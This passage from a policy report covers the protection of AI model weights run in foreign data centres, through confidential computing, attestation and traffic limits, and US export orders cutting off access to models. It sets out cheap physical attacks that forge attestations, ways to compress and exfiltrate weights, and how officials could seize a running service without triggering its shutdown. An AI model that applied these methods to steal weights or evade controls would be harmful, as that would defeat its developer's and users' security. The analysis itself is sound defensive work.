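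Later work is more optimistic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements meant to put SL5 within developers' reach by 2028 or 2029. Its threat model is an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that SL5 facilities for running finished models could be built now with proven technology. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency services rather than general use. RAND also extended its security scale in July to cover the know-how behind the models.

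Developers say little about which security level they have reached. *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, gives the speaker's own estimate because the levels were not public. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company. A report covered by TIME in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither existing data centers nor AI labs could prevent theft by states.

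The scale ranks attackers by skill and resources, which only partly capture the threat from a host state. A small country with few hackers might rank low, yet it could send police into the data center. The SL5 measures also depend on the developer controlling who enters. Thiergart and colleagues would let people near the machines unescorted only after the developer had vetted them thoroughly, and state inspectors are unlikely to submit to that.

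### Loading encrypted weights in a host state

Suppose a developer in California wants to run its model on rented servers in Mumbai without letting anyone there read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for this, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights in California and sends the encrypted file to Mumbai. Anyone who copies the file there still needs the key to read it.
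2. The server in Mumbai starts a sealed compartment, known as a trusted execution environment. The hardware keeps the server's own administrator from reading its memory.
3. The hardware measures the software in the compartment and signs the result with a secret key built into the machine. This cryptographic proof is called remote attestation.
4. A key server in California checks the signature and compares the software with the version the developer approved. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this compartment can open.
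5. The compartment decrypts the weights, and the GPU calculates with them. At this moment the weights must be readable inside the chip.
6. The answer leaves the compartment, encrypted if the customer wants to hide it from the data center too.

The developer cannot avoid step 5, because the chip has to multiply the actual numbers in the weights. Researchers have found ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for a large AI model.

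Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This protects most of the route the weights travel, so a thief cannot steal them just by tapping these links and has to attack the hardware, the software in the compartment or the key server.

### What each defence can do

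Keeping the encryption keys outside the host state protects the stored weights and lets the developer decide each time whether the model may start. Apple gave up similar control over stored data when it moved its iCloud keys to China. The developer also has to choose who runs the key server. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the cloud company, or anyone who took over the developer's account, could change the rules for releasing the keys and decrypt the weights.

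RAND's two highest security levels require keys that the sealed compartment creates and never releases. That is good advice where the developer trusts the data center, but in a host state it would put the key and the weights in the same place. The state could also store the encrypted file for years and wait for a leaked key or an advance in code-breaking, although the model would probably be out of date by then.

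Confidential computing is effective against a curious administrator or a hacker who has taken over the server's ordinary software, but much less so against someone with the tools and time to attack the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of the main technologies, explains that a customer must still trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's version, likewise does not cover sophisticated attacks in which someone opens the chip's package.

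Attestation proves which software the machine loaded, but the software may still have flaws. A developer that finds one must configure its key server to deny keys to the old version, or an attacker could run that version and exploit the flaw. Ordinary attestation also does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

Tamper-evident hardware is designed to detect someone opening the machine, and it can erase its secrets in response. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection wherever readable data exist inside the chip, including the parts that do the calculations. They found that current commercial chips don't meet this standard. Blackwell, for example, relies on a separate processor to isolate its memory and verify its code.

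Remote revocation means refusing to release the keys again. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A machine that has already loaded them can keep running the model, so the developer also needs a way to stop it. Google's sealed version of Gemini, for example, shuts down when it loses its connection. Revocation cannot delete a readable copy that someone has already made. It also lets the developer cut off service, which worries many host states, so a government may refuse to buy a model protected this way.

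### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Physical attacks on these protections are much cheaper than many people had assumed. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for spying on a server's memory at about $170,000. In 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed how to build it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

The table compares three of these attacks. In each, the researchers had to install a device between the server's memory and its processor.

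| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Products affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory; indirectly, Nvidia's confidential computing |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | Protected data | A key for signing attestations | Keys for signing attestations, and other secret keys |
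| Manufacturers' reply | Physical attacks are out of scope | Physical attacks are out of scope | Physical attacks are out of scope; no fixes planned |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM and used it to extract sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers, according to KU Leuven. The same researchers had attacked AMD's protections in late 2024 with equipment costing $10, SecurityWeek reported.

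TEE.fail matters most for the Mumbai example because it broke the check in step 4. With a stolen signing key, Chuang and colleagues could forge proof that a machine was running protected software. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran AI software with no protection. A host state that could do this might get the developer's key server to send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

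The researchers did not take the weights of a large commercial model. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, a separate 2024 attack called HyperTheft recovered weights from protected hardware by observing encrypted memory. It is unclear how well that method would work on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the processors' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. Changing this requires new hardware, so a software update would not be enough. By August 2026, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD had begun to narrow the range of physical attacks it considers out of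 scope.

The manufacturers' position makes sense for a well-guarded data center in the developer's own country, where an outsider would struggle to install anything, but guards at a data center in a host state may have to give the attacker access.

Some services check that a machine is in a trusted data center, or give secrets only to processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues describe both methods. A developer could use them to refuse a forged request from an unknown laboratory, but they would not protect an approved machine if the police took over its data center.

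### How long copying takes

Suppose a thief has broken into a server remotely and can read the weights of a model with one trillion parameters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the file is 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries 1.25 gigabytes each second, so the thief could send the whole file out in about 27 minutes.

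Suppose the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes leave the data center each day. That is still enough to send ten pages of plain text a day to each of about 330,000 users, but sending the weights would take 200 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network.

A thief can compress a model's weights before stealing them, so that there is less data to transfer. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to about a sixteenth of its size. Its accuracy on a standard test fell by 1.6% after some extra training, which used about 0.01% as much data as the original training. A thief can accept this extra work, although it would be impractical for a company that needs to answer users quickly. Brown and colleagues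 estimate that larger models might shrink a hundredfold or more, but they did not confirm this with a full test of a large model.

A simplified version of their formula gives the time in days:

T = M ÷ (c × B × s)

M is the size of the model, c is the factor by which compression shrinks it, B is the amount of data that may leave each day, and s is the share of that data the thief can use. The share matters because the thief may have to hide the weights inside normal answers to users.

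| | Full file, 2 TB | Compressed 16 times, 125 GB | Compressed 100 times, 20 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 10 GB a day, thief uses all of it | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| 10 GB a day, thief uses 1% of it | 55 years | 3.4 years | 200 days |

A slower theft also gives the developer more chances to notice it. If the developer has a 1% chance of detecting the thief each day, a thief who needs 200 days has about a 13% chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs 12.5 days has an 88% chance.

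The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about traffic limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they would harm customers without stopping thieves. Anthropic already uses them, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

In a host state, these limits help against hackers abroad and against officials trying to steal the weights undetected. They do little against a police raid, because police can plug in a drive, which Brown and colleagues assume the thief cannot do. If the police could get readable weights out of the machine, a drive that writes 2 gigabytes a second could copy the whole model in about 17 minutes. Officials could also remove the equipment that enforces the limit. Protection would then depend entirely on the sealed hardware.

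### Using the model without copying it

A state may not need a copy of the weights to use a model. If its security agency wants to search intercepted messages for a few weeks, the agency can take over the running service and send the model prompts. Encryption and traffic limits might work perfectly and still not prevent this, because the weights never leave the chips.

The two kinds of loss have different consequences:

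| | The state copies the weights | The state takes over the running service |
|---|---|---|
| Where it can use the model | Anywhere with suitable chips | Only on the machines it controls |
| For how long | Indefinitely | Until the machines stop or need new keys |
| Can it retrain the model? | Yes | Not if the sealed hardware holds |
| Can it pass the model to others? | Yes | It can share access but not the model |
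| What the developer can still do | Very little | Withhold keys and updates |

How easily a state can take over the service depends mostly on who runs it. A local operator can accept a state agency as an ordinary customer. If the operator also runs the safety filters outside the sealed compartment, officials can order it to switch them off without needing access to the weights.

A developer can make this harder by putting the filters inside the compartment with the model. Attestation would then reveal any change to the filters the next time the machine requested a key. But the filters would not recognize every harmful request, and a state could use the unchanged service within its rules without triggering an alert.

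Whether the weights stay protected also depends on how officials carry out the seizure. If they unplug the machines, the readable weights disappear from memory and only the encrypted file remains, so they would do better to keep everything running. If the model is set to shut down when it loses contact with the developer, officials could avoid triggering the shutdown by leaving the connection open. They could also order the staff to say nothing, and the developer might see only normal service with heavy use by a new customer.

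A state could also train its own model on answers collected from the original. Brown and colleagues note that models made this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. They are therefore a poor substitute for the weights, though they may be good enough for a narrow task such as sorting messages.

### Keeping the strongest models at home

The surest way to avoid losing a model's weights in another state is to keep them out of it. Developers already choose which models to host abroad, as Anthropic did when it left Mythos off Amazon's servers in India. A developer's home government may also forbid the export of certain weights.

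An older model is worth less to a thief, particularly once anyone can download an open-weight model of similar ability. But if the older model was good at finding security flaws when it was new, a stolen copy without safeguards could still help someone attack software that nobody has updated.

Smaller models are also easier to copy. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Under the limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy it out in six days, or in nine hours after compressing it sixteenfold. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic limits assume a model much larger than the output its users need. A developer that hosts a small model abroad should therefore choose one whose theft it could tolerate, rather than rely on the limit to protect it.

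Hosting only weaker models also disadvantages the host state. A hospital that must process its records locally would get worse answers than a hospital elsewhere, and officials might reasonably see this as discrimination. OpenAI's plan with Tata would avoid that complaint in India but would put its most valuable weights at risk.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a possible compromise, in which a weaker model serves users and sends a few short questions to a stronger, better-protected one. The weaker model could run in the host state and the stronger one in the developer's home state. A doctor in Pune would then get some of the benefit of the stronger model without its weights entering India. But if a question contained details of her patient's illness, sending it abroad could break the same localization rule that led the developer to run the weaker model in India.

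## What the developer's own government can order

A developer that keeps its strongest models at home protects them from the host state, but not from its own government. For most leading developers, that is the US government, which can demand data that American companies hold abroad. In June 2026, it also got two AI models withdrawn worldwide within hours.

### Data that American companies hold abroad

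In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails stored on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Act requires communications and cloud companies to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Investigators still generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of an account, and the Act does not require a company to decrypt data it cannot read.

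If an American investigator had a warrant for the conversations of the insurance clerk in Mumbai, OpenAI would probably have to produce them, because it controls them even though it stores them in India. American investigators already use warrants to get ChatGPT records, as Forbes reported in October 2025. The Act would not help an investigator get the model itself, since it covers customers' communications and records, not a developer's own weights.

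A company can ask a court to cancel an order if complying would break the law of a country with a CLOUD Act agreement, such as Britain or Australia. For other countries, it must rely on an older doctrine under which judges weigh the two countries' interests.

A local operator can do more than a local server to keep data beyond the reach of the developer's government. American courts decide whether a company controls data by asking whether it has a legal right to obtain the data, and some also ask whether it could do so in practice. Microsoft can argue that it has no such right to the records of 21Vianet's customers in China. OpenAI would struggle to make the same argument about data on its own disks in India.

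### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate committee investigating public purchasing. The committee asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened. He also said that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded but must comply with valid ones.

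A few months earlier, Microsoft had finished a project to keep European customers' data in Europe, so the testimony concerned data already stored locally. Carniaux did not report any actual disclosure, and he was describing an ordinary legal duty that Microsoft's American competitors share.

Six days later Microsoft announced three kinds of "sovereign cloud" for Europe. In the first, Microsoft still runs the data centers, but staff living in Europe control and record any remote access, and customers can hold their own encryption keys. In the second, customers run Microsoft's software on their own hardware. In the third, a local company runs the cloud, such as Bleu in France (owned by Orange and Capgemini) or Delos in Germany.

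The first kind leaves Microsoft in control of the service, so an American court could still order it to hand over any data it can read. The other two make it much easier for Microsoft to argue that it doesn't control the data. For AI, they also require the customer or the operator to hold the model's weights.

None of this guarantees that the service will continue. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. An AI developer could similarly leave a copy of its weights with a trusted party abroad, but sending the weights abroad would itself be an export.

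### The rule on exporting model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the first general controls on exporting model weights. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The department also claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips covered by the rule.

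Exporting covered weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions. A company based in the United States or one of 18 allied places could have sent them to most of the world without a licence if the facility storing them met certain security standards. An American developer could have used this exception to run its model in Mumbai, but it could not have put the weights in Shanghai or Moscow. A Chinese or Russian demand for local inference would therefore have conflicted with American law.

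The weights controls never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data center providing significant computing power (roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center that already has its chips later takes on such customers.

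This leaves no general rule on where a developer may store its weights. A developer can put a model in India without a routine licence, but its own government can still impose a requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

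These regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, and any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

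Anthropic said the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials notify a particular company by letter that it needs a licence when its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Officials had often sent such letters about chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)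 describes using them to impose a worldwide licence requirement as unprecedented.

The weakest part of the government's case was its treatment of access as an export. A person who sends a prompt to a server in Virginia receives an answer but not the weights. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

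Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one possible answer, that users can extract some of a model's abilities by training a competing model on its replies. It finds this unconvincing, since the regulations don't treat ordinary compiled software as released source code merely because someone might laboriously reverse-engineer it.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order and whether he had followed the required procedures (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the bureau that administers export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order before any court ruled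 on whether it was lawful.

The government withdrew the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on its releases. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day. The government kept some influence over later models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes an unpublished August framework as voluntary in name only.

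### Whether a copy abroad would have been exempt

The quoted text of the order does not exempt models hosted outside the United States. "Re-export" means sending an item from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" is a change of user or use within a foreign country. On the government's reading, Anthropic would have needed a licence if it had kept a copy of Mythos in Mumbai and opened it to an Indian bank. Even Anthropic's Indian subsidiary would have counted as a foreign person.

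On the critics' narrower reading, answering the bank's prompts would not be an export, so the bank could have used the model without a licence. The same would be true of a model in Virginia, so hosting it in India would not have helped. Hosting it there could even have hurt Anthropic's legal position, because the critics accept that export law applies most clearly to the weights themselves. On either reading, Anthropic would have needed a licence to send an updated version of Mythos to Mumbai.

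The order is harder to apply to a copy that was already in India when the letter arrived. It required a licence before an export but did not explicitly require Anthropic to bring back existing copies. Storing the copy there might have been lawful even if letting anyone use it was not.

Whether the model would actually have stopped depends on who could switch it off:

| Hosting arrangement | Could the developer stop the model? | Could others keep it running? |
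|---|---|---|
| Served from the United States | Yes | No |
| Developer-run servers in the host state | Yes | Only if the state took over the servers first |
| Local operator with readable weights | Only if the operator cooperated | Yes, without updates and at the risk of American penalties |
| Sealed weights that need the developer's approval | Yes | No, if the seal held |
| Open weights, already published | No | Yes |

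The local operator would not have received Commerce's letter to Anthropic, but Commerce could have sent the operator a separate one. The United States claims authority under its export rules over American technology anywhere in the world, and an operator that depends on American chips or cloud software would have reason to obey. The rules generally do not cover software that is already freely available, including published model weights.

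### How other countries reacted

The order affected allies as much as rivals. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026), which also reports that NATO lost access to Mythos without notice.

India's finance minister had called the security risks from Mythos unprecedented before the order. After it, the government asked Niti Aayog, its policy institute, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that by July the IT ministry was building its own way to test important software instead of waiting for Mythos. The ministry continued even though Anthropic had restored Fable by then.

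European officials were more conciliatory in public. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" for the United States (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). National politicians reacted more sharply. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right called for European AI.

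*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the order also worked against the administration's own policy of getting other countries to adopt American AI. A government deciding whether to build its hospitals' systems around an American model now has to consider that Washington may withdraw the model over a dispute that doesn't involve that government.

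### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to penalize American companies for building AI data centers in other countries. He first said the government would not allow it, then said companies could do it but would pay "a tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", and said he would stop a project in Finland.

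Trump gave no tax rate, date or legal basis. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he also said he had not yet told his own officials. No order or bill to carry out the threat appears to have followed by early December, and a new tax would normally need Congress's approval. The threat also conflicts with the chip rule that had taken effect the day before. That rule requires new licences for sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, but exempts many shipments to American companies there.

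If Trump did impose the tax, it would make local inference more expensive in every host state. Its effect on OpenAI's plan with Tata would depend on the wording, because OpenAI would be renting rather than building. A developer might respond by renting more from local companies, which would give it less control over its weights than it would have in its own building.

### When two governments give opposite orders

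Suppose an American developer runs its model in a rented data center in Mumbai, and several Indian hospitals use it to read scans. On Friday the US government orders the developer to cut off all foreign users. On Saturday an Indian court, at the hospitals' request, orders the developer to keep the service running for 30 days.

The developer cannot obey both the American government and the Indian court. Its executives live in California and could face up to 20 years in prison for breaking American export law, so it would probably switch the model off. The Indian court could then fine its subsidiary or seize its equipment, but neither penalty would restore the model if the machines needed a key from California. If a Tata company held readable weights, the court could order that company to keep the model running, and Tata would then face the conflicting demands instead of the developer.

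In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the court had ruled. Although the sanctions did not come from Microsoft's home state, the case shows that a company may act on foreign law in India before any Indian authority can intervene.

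In 2019 an American judge held three Chinese banks in contempt for refusing to hand over records in an investigation of North Korea's finances, and fined them $50,000 a day. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through a treaty, but an appeals court upheld the judge's decision. An American AI developer with logs in Shanghai could make a similar argument under China's Data Security Law, but could not count on winning. If it obeyed an American order to hand over the logs, China might punish its staff there.

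European law also restricts disclosures to foreign courts, and the Schrems II judgment made European customers more alert to American access to their data. But European law does not bind American judges. A developer can reduce the conflict between American orders and European law by collecting less data or letting a local company hold it, though either makes it somewhat harder to monitor for misuse.

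### Whether the risk of a cut-off justifies localization

The June order gives governments a much better reason than before to worry about dependence. A hospital or power company can't responsibly rely on a single model that may suddenly become unavailable.

Most localization rules would not have prevented the cut-off. Rules on where data is stored do not keep the model available, and a developer that runs the model on local servers can still shut it down. Having a local operator run the model offers more protection, but a developer may reasonably refuse to hand over its best weights.

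Legal ownership of a model's weights is neither necessary nor enough to prevent a cut-off. Critics of localization argue that only ownership prevents one, and they are mostly right about who holds power over a closed model. But an Indian ministry that downloads an open-weight model does not own it, and the developer still cannot switch it off. An Indian company that owns its model but runs it on an American cloud can still lose access to the servers. To be safe from a foreign government's cut-off order, a state needs a readable copy of the weights, the legal freedom to use it and machines that the foreign government cannot stop. Localization can help with the last of these, because the machines' location affects who can stop them.

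A state that relies on open-weight models may have to settle for weaker ones. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) notes that these models can do many commercial and government tasks, but that India has fewer proven alternatives for advanced coding and cybersecurity.

A backup model is cheaper than a general localization law and protects better against a sudden cut-off. The hospitals in Mumbai could normally use the best foreign model and keep an open-weight model ready on Indian servers. They would have to test the backup regularly on their own scans, since a weaker model may miss things their doctors have come to expect the usual model to find.

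## When states gain leverage and when they do not

A country with a good backup model can more easily do without the foreign one, so its threats to ban foreign developers are more believable. Whether a threat works also depends on how much the developer wants to stay and on what compliance would put at risk.

### A simple bargaining argument

Suppose a state tells a foreign AI developer to run its model locally or leave. The developer should comply if

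V > C + R

V is the value to the developer of staying, C is the cost of complying, and R is the expected damage to its weights and reputation. If the developer refuses, the state should carry out the ban if

K > S

K is how much the state values control, and S is what the country loses without the service. S is small when users can switch to a substitute that is almost as good.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer earns $200 million a year in a country, and local servers and staff would cost it $60 million. It sees a 1% chance each year that its weights will be stolen, which would cost it $5 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. It also expects to lose $40 million from customers elsewhere who dislike the arrangement. Complying would cost $150 million in all, so staying is still worthwhile.

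The state values control at $300 million a year, but its businesses would lose $500 million without the service, so the state would be better off not carrying out the ban. If the developer knows this, it can refuse to comply and keep its revenue. If it is unsure, it should comply only if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 75%, because above that point the expected loss of revenue from refusing exceeds the $150 million cost of complying.

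Now a good open-weight model comes out. Businesses would lose only $100 million from a ban, so the state's threat becomes believable. But some of the developer's customers switch to the new model, and its revenue falls to $120 million. Complying is no longer worth the $150 million it would cost, so the developer refuses and the state blocks its model. A good substitute strengthens the state's threat but also gives the developer less reason to give in.

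The developer could still offer the state an older local model instead of its best one. If the older model's theft would cost only $1 billion, the total cost of complying would fall to $110 million, and staying would be worthwhile again.

### How the known cases turned out

The table applies this argument to cases in which a state made demands of a foreign technology company. Most of these cases involve older services because few AI disputes have ended.

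| Case | Market | Local staff and assets | Substitutes | Outcome | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search in China, 2010 | About a third of searches | Offices and hundreds of staff | Baidu | Left the mainland | Only if reputation and security count heavily |
| LinkedIn in Russia, 2016 | About 6 million users | None | Russian job sites | Refused and was blocked | Yes |
| Facebook and Twitter in Russia, 2015–2022 | Large | Little or none | VKontakte | Refused; fined for years, then blocked | Partly |
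| Apple's iCloud in China, 2018, and AI service, 2026 | One of Apple's largest | Staff, shops and suppliers | Chinese phones and AI models | Complied | Yes |
| Card networks in India, 2018–2022 | Large and growing | Offices and staff | Visa and India's own RuPay | Complied | Yes |
| Facebook in Vietnam, 2020 | About 60 million users | Servers in local telecom networks | The Vietnamese app Zalo | Complied | Yes |
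| Apple and Google over a Russian voting app, 2021 | Large | Staff in Moscow | Few | Complied | Not on money alone |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Small | None | Other chatbots | Refused and was ordered to stop | Yes |
| Apple's encrypted backups in Britain, 2025 | Large | Offices, shops and staff | Other phones | Withdrew the feature; state narrowed its demand | No |
| TikTok in the United States, 2024–2026 | About 170 million users | Offices and staff | Instagram and YouTube | Owner gave up control after repeated delays to a ban | Partly |
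| Foreign AI in Russia, 2026 | Small for American developers | None | Open-weight Chinese models | State retreated | Yes |

The voting app is the clearest case that financial costs fail to explain. Apple and Google gave in because Russian officials threatened their employees, which has little to do with the value of the Russian market. One could count the danger to employees as a cost of refusing, but it has no obvious monetary value.

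The argument also explains timing poorly. Russia had a popular domestic social network long before it blocked Facebook, so users could probably have borne the loss of Facebook years earlier. The invasion of Ukraine seems to have made the government value control more. American officials likewise kept delaying the TikTok ban after the Supreme Court upheld it, although several American apps could have replaced TikTok.

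Google's departure from China shows why the inequality is hard to test. Google left after hackers in China had attacked its systems and activists' email accounts, and it no longer wanted to censor its results. That choice fits the inequality if Google valued its security and reputation highly enough, but almost any choice would fit with the right values, and nobody outside the companies and governments knows what those values are. The cases are also famous ones, and many other companies may have quietly complied or never entered a market. These cases therefore do not prove the argument, though it is a useful guide to what each side might weigh.

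### Why Russia dropped its ban on foreign AI

Russia's March 2026 draft law would have let the authorities ban or restrict "cross-border" AI in cases specified by law. Osborn reported for Reuters that the largest services would also have had to store their Russian users' data in Russia for three years. By June the government had removed the power to ban foreign models, and there are several plausible explanations for the change.

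Powerful companies opposed the bill early. More than 150 experts took part in the consultation, including representatives of the state oil company Rosneft, the telecom company MegaFon and the Chamber of Commerce and Industry, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs* (2026). They warned that the bill would raise costs, delay products, drive development abroad and deprive Russians of advanced tools, such as those for medical diagnosis.

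They objected most strongly to the rules for "sovereign" and "national" models. The draft required developers to build both kinds entirely in Russia, on Russian data and under the direction of Russian citizens and companies. Rosneft said this was technically impossible because there was too little Russian-language data and computing power. Three business associations said no model in Russia met the conditions because all used foreign components.

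Those components are mostly Chinese. On Yandex AI Studio, a cloud platform for businesses, Yandex's own models processed only 54% of tokens (the pieces of text that models take in and produce) in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). On the MWS Cloud platform, customers used Chinese models 11 times as much in those six months as in all of 2025.

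Even these figures understate the dependence, because Yandex starts from Qwen's weights when it trains some of its own models. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe concluded from tests that four of five leading Russian models were built on Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews's *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The exception, Sberbank's GigaChat, failed some fairly basic tasks. Cost is one reason to use foreign weights. Russia's T-Bank says that building on existing models costs up to 90% less than training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

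The newspaper Izvestia gave this dependence as one reason for the retreat. Officials feared that a sudden switch to Russian models would slow the country's AI development, according to Infox.ru's summary of the Izvestia report, *В России передумали запрещать нейросети до 2032 года* (2026). Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that experts told Izvestia a ban would have shut down working products built on open models such as DeepSeek.

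But a ban on cross-border AI would not necessarily have affected those products. The Russian lawyer Kirill Dyakov, whom Osborn cites, took "cross-border" to mean models that send users' data to developers abroad. He thought Russian organizations could safely run Qwen or DeepSeek on their own servers. On his reading, reliance on Chinese weights was a good reason to drop the Russian-only development rules, but a weaker reason to drop the ban.

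Denuo links the removal of the ban from the bill to the presidential council's criticism, but that criticism concerned the Civil Code and copyright, so it may better explain other deletions. According to MEXC's *Russia bets on domestic AI but won’t ban foreign models* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that the government had revised the bill in response to businesses' suggestions and that companies should choose their own technology. The government has not published its internal discussions, so it is unclear which reason mattered most.

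The retreat was also partial. The government can still reserve uses for Russian models, and the final law relaxed the rules enough for Russian companies to qualify. A source told the news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and that Yandex's met the criteria for a national one.

### Developers that had already stayed away

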